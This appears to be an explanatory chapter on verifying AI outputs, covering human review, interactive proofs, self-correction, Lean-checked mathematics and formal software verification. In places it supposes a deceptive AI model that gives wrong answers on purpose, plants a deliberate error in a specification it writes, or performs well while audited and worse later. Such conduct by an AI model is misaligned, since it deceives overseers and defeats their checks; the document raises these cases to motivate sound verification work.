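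Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a way for people and AI to do better together than either did alone. Both judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI fact-checker got 87.7% right, so people would have needed a ratio of about 7 to improve on it across all the sentences. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it got only 60.5% right, so they would have needed a ratio of only about 1.5.

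Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people on those 280 sentences. The table counts disagreeing with the AI's verdict as overturning it.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | h/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 2.1 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 3.1 |

The improvement when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant, so the evidence mainly stopped people from rejecting correct verdicts. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. In a further test, Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence, and used the AI's verdict for the other sentences. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

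This approach worked much less well across a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people on questions that included science, long documents and detecting deception. The AI model, GPT-5-mini, got 68.9% right, and the best way of combining its answers with people's got 69.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to identifying them.

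Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

An aid that helps at first may stop helping. When Jain and colleagues ran a later test with the same pool of people, who had become better at fact-checking, seeing the evidence no longer helped them significantly. Also seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

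An organisation that relies on human review needs to keep measuring how well the review works. It could mix known right and wrong answers into each reviewer's normal work and count how many of each the reviewer overturns. If a model is 99% accurate and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, the reviewer must overturn fewer than about 0.6% of right answers for review to fix more errors than it introduces. By the rule of three, to show this with 95% confidence, the reviewer would have to check about 500 right answers without overturning any.

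## Proofs and checks that hold for every input

Human reviewers miss some wrong answers and reject some right ones, so their work has an average error rate too. But Bob can check some answers with certainty. Suppose he asked the model to solve 3x − 26 = 100, and the model gave 42. He can replace x with 42 and find that 126 − 26 is 100, so the answer is right. This check works whether 42 came from a good model, a bad one or a deceptive one.

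### What a verifier guarantees

Amit and colleagues base their self-proving models on interactive proofs, a theory from the 1980s for checking claims from a powerful but untrusted source. The model gives an answer y to an input x. The verifier, a fast program written by people for one kind of question, can then query the model before accepting or rejecting y.

The verifier must have two properties. Completeness means that some honest prover can always get the verifier to accept the correct answer, whatever the input. Soundness means that, on every input and whatever the model does, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the soundness error. This bound holds even if the model has unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code, as long as it can't predict the verifier's random choices.

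A model's verifiability, β, is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a random input from the input distribution. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, and the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted is at most s. Therefore

β ≤ Pr[ the answer is right ] + s, which gives Pr[ the answer is right ] ≥ β − s.

If the verifier accepts 96% of a model's answers and s is 1%, at least 95% of the answers are right. An auditor can estimate β without human labels by running the verifier on a sample. But this bound is an average, so Bob has to rely on soundness for his own question.

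Some verifiers need only the model's answer. Suppose a company asks a model to multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, and gets back C. The ordinary method of multiplying them takes a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that a verifier can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million multiplications. If C contains any error, the two results differ for at least half of the possible columns. Repeating the check with 20 random columns reduces the chance of accepting a wrong C to less than one in a million.

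The soundness error is the chance that the verifier accepts a given wrong answer, which can differ from the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Suppose the soundness error is 1% and a model always gets a particular question wrong. A user who keeps asking until the verifier accepts could have up to a 63% chance of accepting a wrong answer within 100 attempts. With a soundness error of one in a million, the chance is at most 0.01%. A system that makes more attempts needs a smaller soundness error to keep this risk low.

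### Training a model to prove its answers

A model can answer questions well but be unable to prove any of its answers. Amit and colleagues studied this with greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and a proof is a pair of integers a and b for which 84a + 30b = 6, such as a = −1 and b = 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 84a + 30b, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

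If the model's answer were 12, the verifier would reject it because 12 doesn't divide 30. If the answer were 3, no proof could exist, because 84a + 30b is always a multiple of 6. This verifier's soundness error is zero.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In one, transcript learning, developers collect records of exchanges in which the verifier accepted and train the model to reproduce them. They can get these records from an ordinary algorithm if a fast one exists. Otherwise, they can sometimes start from the solution and construct a problem to fit it. For example, some cryptographic systems need a large prime p along with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard, but it's easy to choose the factors, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime. A model that learns from such examples may pick up quirks of how the developers constructed them and do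 worse on other problems.

In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and learns only from those the verifier accepts. The method needs no example proofs, but a model whose proofs never pass learns nothing, so developers can first train it with transcript learning. Variants of this reinforcement learning method are now common in training language models.

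The experiment used a small model (6.3 million parameters) and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In the last row of the table, the training examples also included intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the proof.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
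| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the last row has the lowest accuracy of the four, but it is the most useful to someone who needs to trust one answer. In selective prediction terms, it has 96% coverage and zero selective risk.

The user learns much less from a rejection. Out of 1,000 answers from the model in the second row, the verifier would accept 603 and reject 397. Of the rejected answers, 385 would be right but lack a valid proof, and 12 would be wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers would therefore be right.

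Verifier feedback took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The intermediate steps helped a lot. The model could also prove answers for some pairs that needed more steps than its training examples showed, so it did more than copy those steps.

Shorter proofs should also make training easier. Under simplifying assumptions that real neural networks don't meet, Amit and colleagues prove a bound on the number of examples transcript learning needs. The bound grows with the square of the proof's length. Their methods still require a separate model for each kind of question.

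### Algorithms that label their certain answers

Some algorithms can guarantee that some of their answers are correct without a separate verifier. Christopher Homan and Lane Hemaspaandra call an algorithm self-knowingly correct if it labels each answer "definitely" or "maybe" and is never wrong when the label is "definitely". *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) describes an example from voting theory.

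In 1876, Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed a way to choose a winner when voters rank all the candidates. A candidate's score is the smallest number of swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots that would let that candidate beat every rival head to head. The candidate with the lowest score wins. Finding the winner is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every election.

Suppose Carol needs 20 more votes to beat Ann and 10 more to beat Ben. Each swap gains Carol at most one vote against one rival, so her score is at least 30. If she is directly below Ann on at least 20 ballots and directly below Ben on at least 10, 30 swaps are enough. The algorithm can check this condition quickly. It outputs "30, definitely" if the condition holds and "maybe" if it fails.

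With m candidates and n voters who rank them at random, the probability of a "maybe" is at most

2(m − 1) × exp(−n / 8m²).

For five candidates, this is about 5% with 1,000 voters and 0.04% with 2,000. Real voters don't choose at random, so "maybe" could be much more common in practice, but every "definitely" answer would still be right.

Erdélyi and colleagues also show that, without such labels, a low error rate can mean little. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein had suggested conditions for a distribution of inputs to count as hard. Erdélyi and colleagues constructed a distribution that meets the three basic conditions but puts almost all its weight on two easy inputs of each length. An algorithm that recognises those two inputs and answers "yes" to everything else is almost never wrong on this distribution, even for a famous NP-hard problem. On inputs of ten binary digits, its error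 rate is at most 2⁻⁹⁰, although it has no method for solving the hard cases. Procaccia and Rosenschein used further conditions for the voting problems they studied.

A language model can also write "definitely" after an answer, but that doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Homan and Hemaspaandra's guarantee comes from a mathematical proof about their algorithm, so users have to trust that the program they run implements that algorithm correctly. If a verifier checks each answer, users only have to trust the verifier.

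### Correcting a program with random questions

In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to use a program that is right on most inputs to get answers that are very probably right on every input. Their method, self-correction, works out the answer for a given input from the program's answers on random inputs.

The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Take the function that multiplies a number by 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Its inputs are the numbers from 0 to 100. Suppose a program P gets five of them wrong, including 20, for which the right answer is 39. Asking P about 20 again will give the same wrong answer. Instead, the user picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and calculates

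P(x + r) − P(r),

keeping remainders after division by 101 throughout. If r is 63, the user asks P about 83 and 63. It answers 76 and 37, and the difference is 39.

Since r is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, x + r is too. If P is wrong on a share ε of inputs, it answers each of the two questions wrongly with probability ε, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 2ε. When both are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). The method is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2ε for every x, including those that P always gets wrong.

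The user can repeat this with new values of r and take the most common result. The table shows the highest possible chance that a majority of the results are wrong when ε is 5%.

| Repetitions | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 11 | 0.03% |
| 21 | 0.00014% |

More repetitions help as long as ε is below 25%. The user only has to add, subtract and count.

Self-correction works even when errors are concentrated on particular inputs. If P's errors all fall on the five inputs where mistakes do the most harm, then in ordinary use P is wrong every time on those five. With self-correction, each query to P is equally likely to be any input, whichever x the user cares about. The chance of a right result is therefore at least 90% for each x, no matter which 5% of inputs P gets wrong, even if they were chosen strategically.

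The program must not have a memory, though. If P still has r stored when it receives x + r, it can subtract r and find x. The user could prevent this by sending the two questions to separate copies that can't communicate. A program with memory could also perform well while an auditor measures ε and get worse later.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found a way to test P without knowing the right answers. The user picks random inputs x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). A program that nearly always passes must agree with some linear function on nearly all inputs. In this example, the user can confirm that it is the right function by comparing just one known value, such as f(1) = 7, with the self-corrected result.

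Self-correction requires a function whose value at any x can be computed from its values at random inputs. Low-degree polynomials have this property too. For a polynomial of degree 3, the values at x + r, x + 2r, x + 3r and x + 4r determine the value at x, and the chance of error is at most 4ε. Some functions used in cryptography also have it.

Most questions people ask language models don't have this structure. A pharmacist can't find the right dose for a child by combining the answers to two random questions. Rewording the question is no substitute for asking random ones, because the new version is still recognisably about the same dose. A model can therefore give the wrong dose every time, whether it has learned the wrong dose or is giving it deliberately.

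### Mathematical proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can now use a verifier on much harder questions. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing such a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

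On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that this proof and some of the others have Lean versions, but that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when they came out. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help. The Lean version lets mathematicians rely on the theorem without knowing how often OpenAI's models make mistakes.

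Later that month, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves focus. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's model found the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI also published a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow some computations must be. The company relied on expert review, including by Nobel laureates, for a quantum physics result announced at the same time.

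Without a formal proof, even the developer may not know which results are right. In February 2026, OpenAI released ordinary written proofs for a set of research problems. After feedback from experts, OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026) reported only that at least five had a high chance of being correct.

Formal proofs can be too long for anyone to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a Lean proof of the same theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, all of which a computer can check.

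### Proofs about software

Programmers often look for bugs with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

Claude's proofs cover 239 places where a test feeds data into a library. Each proof shows that the compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 MB (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, and Claude fixed bugs it found along the way.

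By the rule of three, three million random tests without a crash would show only that the crash rate is probably below one in a million. An attacker could still search for an input that causes a crash. The proofs cover every input up to the size limit, of which there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million.

Google DeepMind used a similar approach on the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent, with human guidance, writes a specification of what the code should do. Other agents then write proofs, which the system accepts only if Lean's kernel checks them against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which establish, among other things, that the protocol's initial exchange of keys stays secret.

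People who rely on this result have to trust about 26,000 other lines instead of the 6.5 million. Those lines contain the specification and a description of how the processor behaves. They are only 0.4% as much text, but that's still a lot to review.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof establishes its formal statement, which may not be what people wanted to know. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. A strategic AI model that writes both the specification and the proof could put a deliberate error in the specification.

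Papers can also claim more than their formal proofs cover. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

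People still have to check what a formal statement means (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026). Good documentation makes this easier. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI release that listed its twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each one. Readers could compare those twelve statements with the papers' claims instead of checking 249 pages of argument.

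For software, deciding what to prove can be harder than proving it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a formal version of some of Anthropic's code and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the formal model and specification it uses. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) adds that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that systems with this label can still have bugs.

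Anthropic's proofs have limits of this kind. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A library could still fail on a larger input or through a function that the tests don't use, and it could give wrong results without crashing.

The checking software can have faults too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying blue check marks beside a very short, bogus proof. A bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text caused the error. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The bug wasn't a flaw in the kernel's logic, but someone who looked only at the check marks would have accepted a false proof. Rechecking important proofs with a separately written kernel gives some protection against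 such bugs.

Many questions have no verifier, including some about software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs break unwritten rules about how a program should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A shop's program might refund a customer twice without crashing, and a general tool would not detect the mistake. It's harder still to write a verifier for whether a patient will respond to a drug or whether a safety experiment supports its conclusion. Debate is meant to address some of these questions, but it relies on a judge who can make mistakes.

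Developers often use AI models to grade ordinary written proofs, but a model's grade doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had marked. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs that a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects.

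The verdicts also depended on the instructions. Requiring strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points, because the model then rejected many correct proofs. When models accepted flawed proofs, they sometimes repeated the faulty step and approved it, or filled a gap with their own argument. Combining 12 judgements from several prompts, and accepting a proof only if at least eight were favourable, improved the smaller models by up to 9 points.

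Newer models would probably score higher, but their scores would still be averages over a set of proofs. Any imperfect judge is likely to accept a flawed proof if a model submits enough of them.
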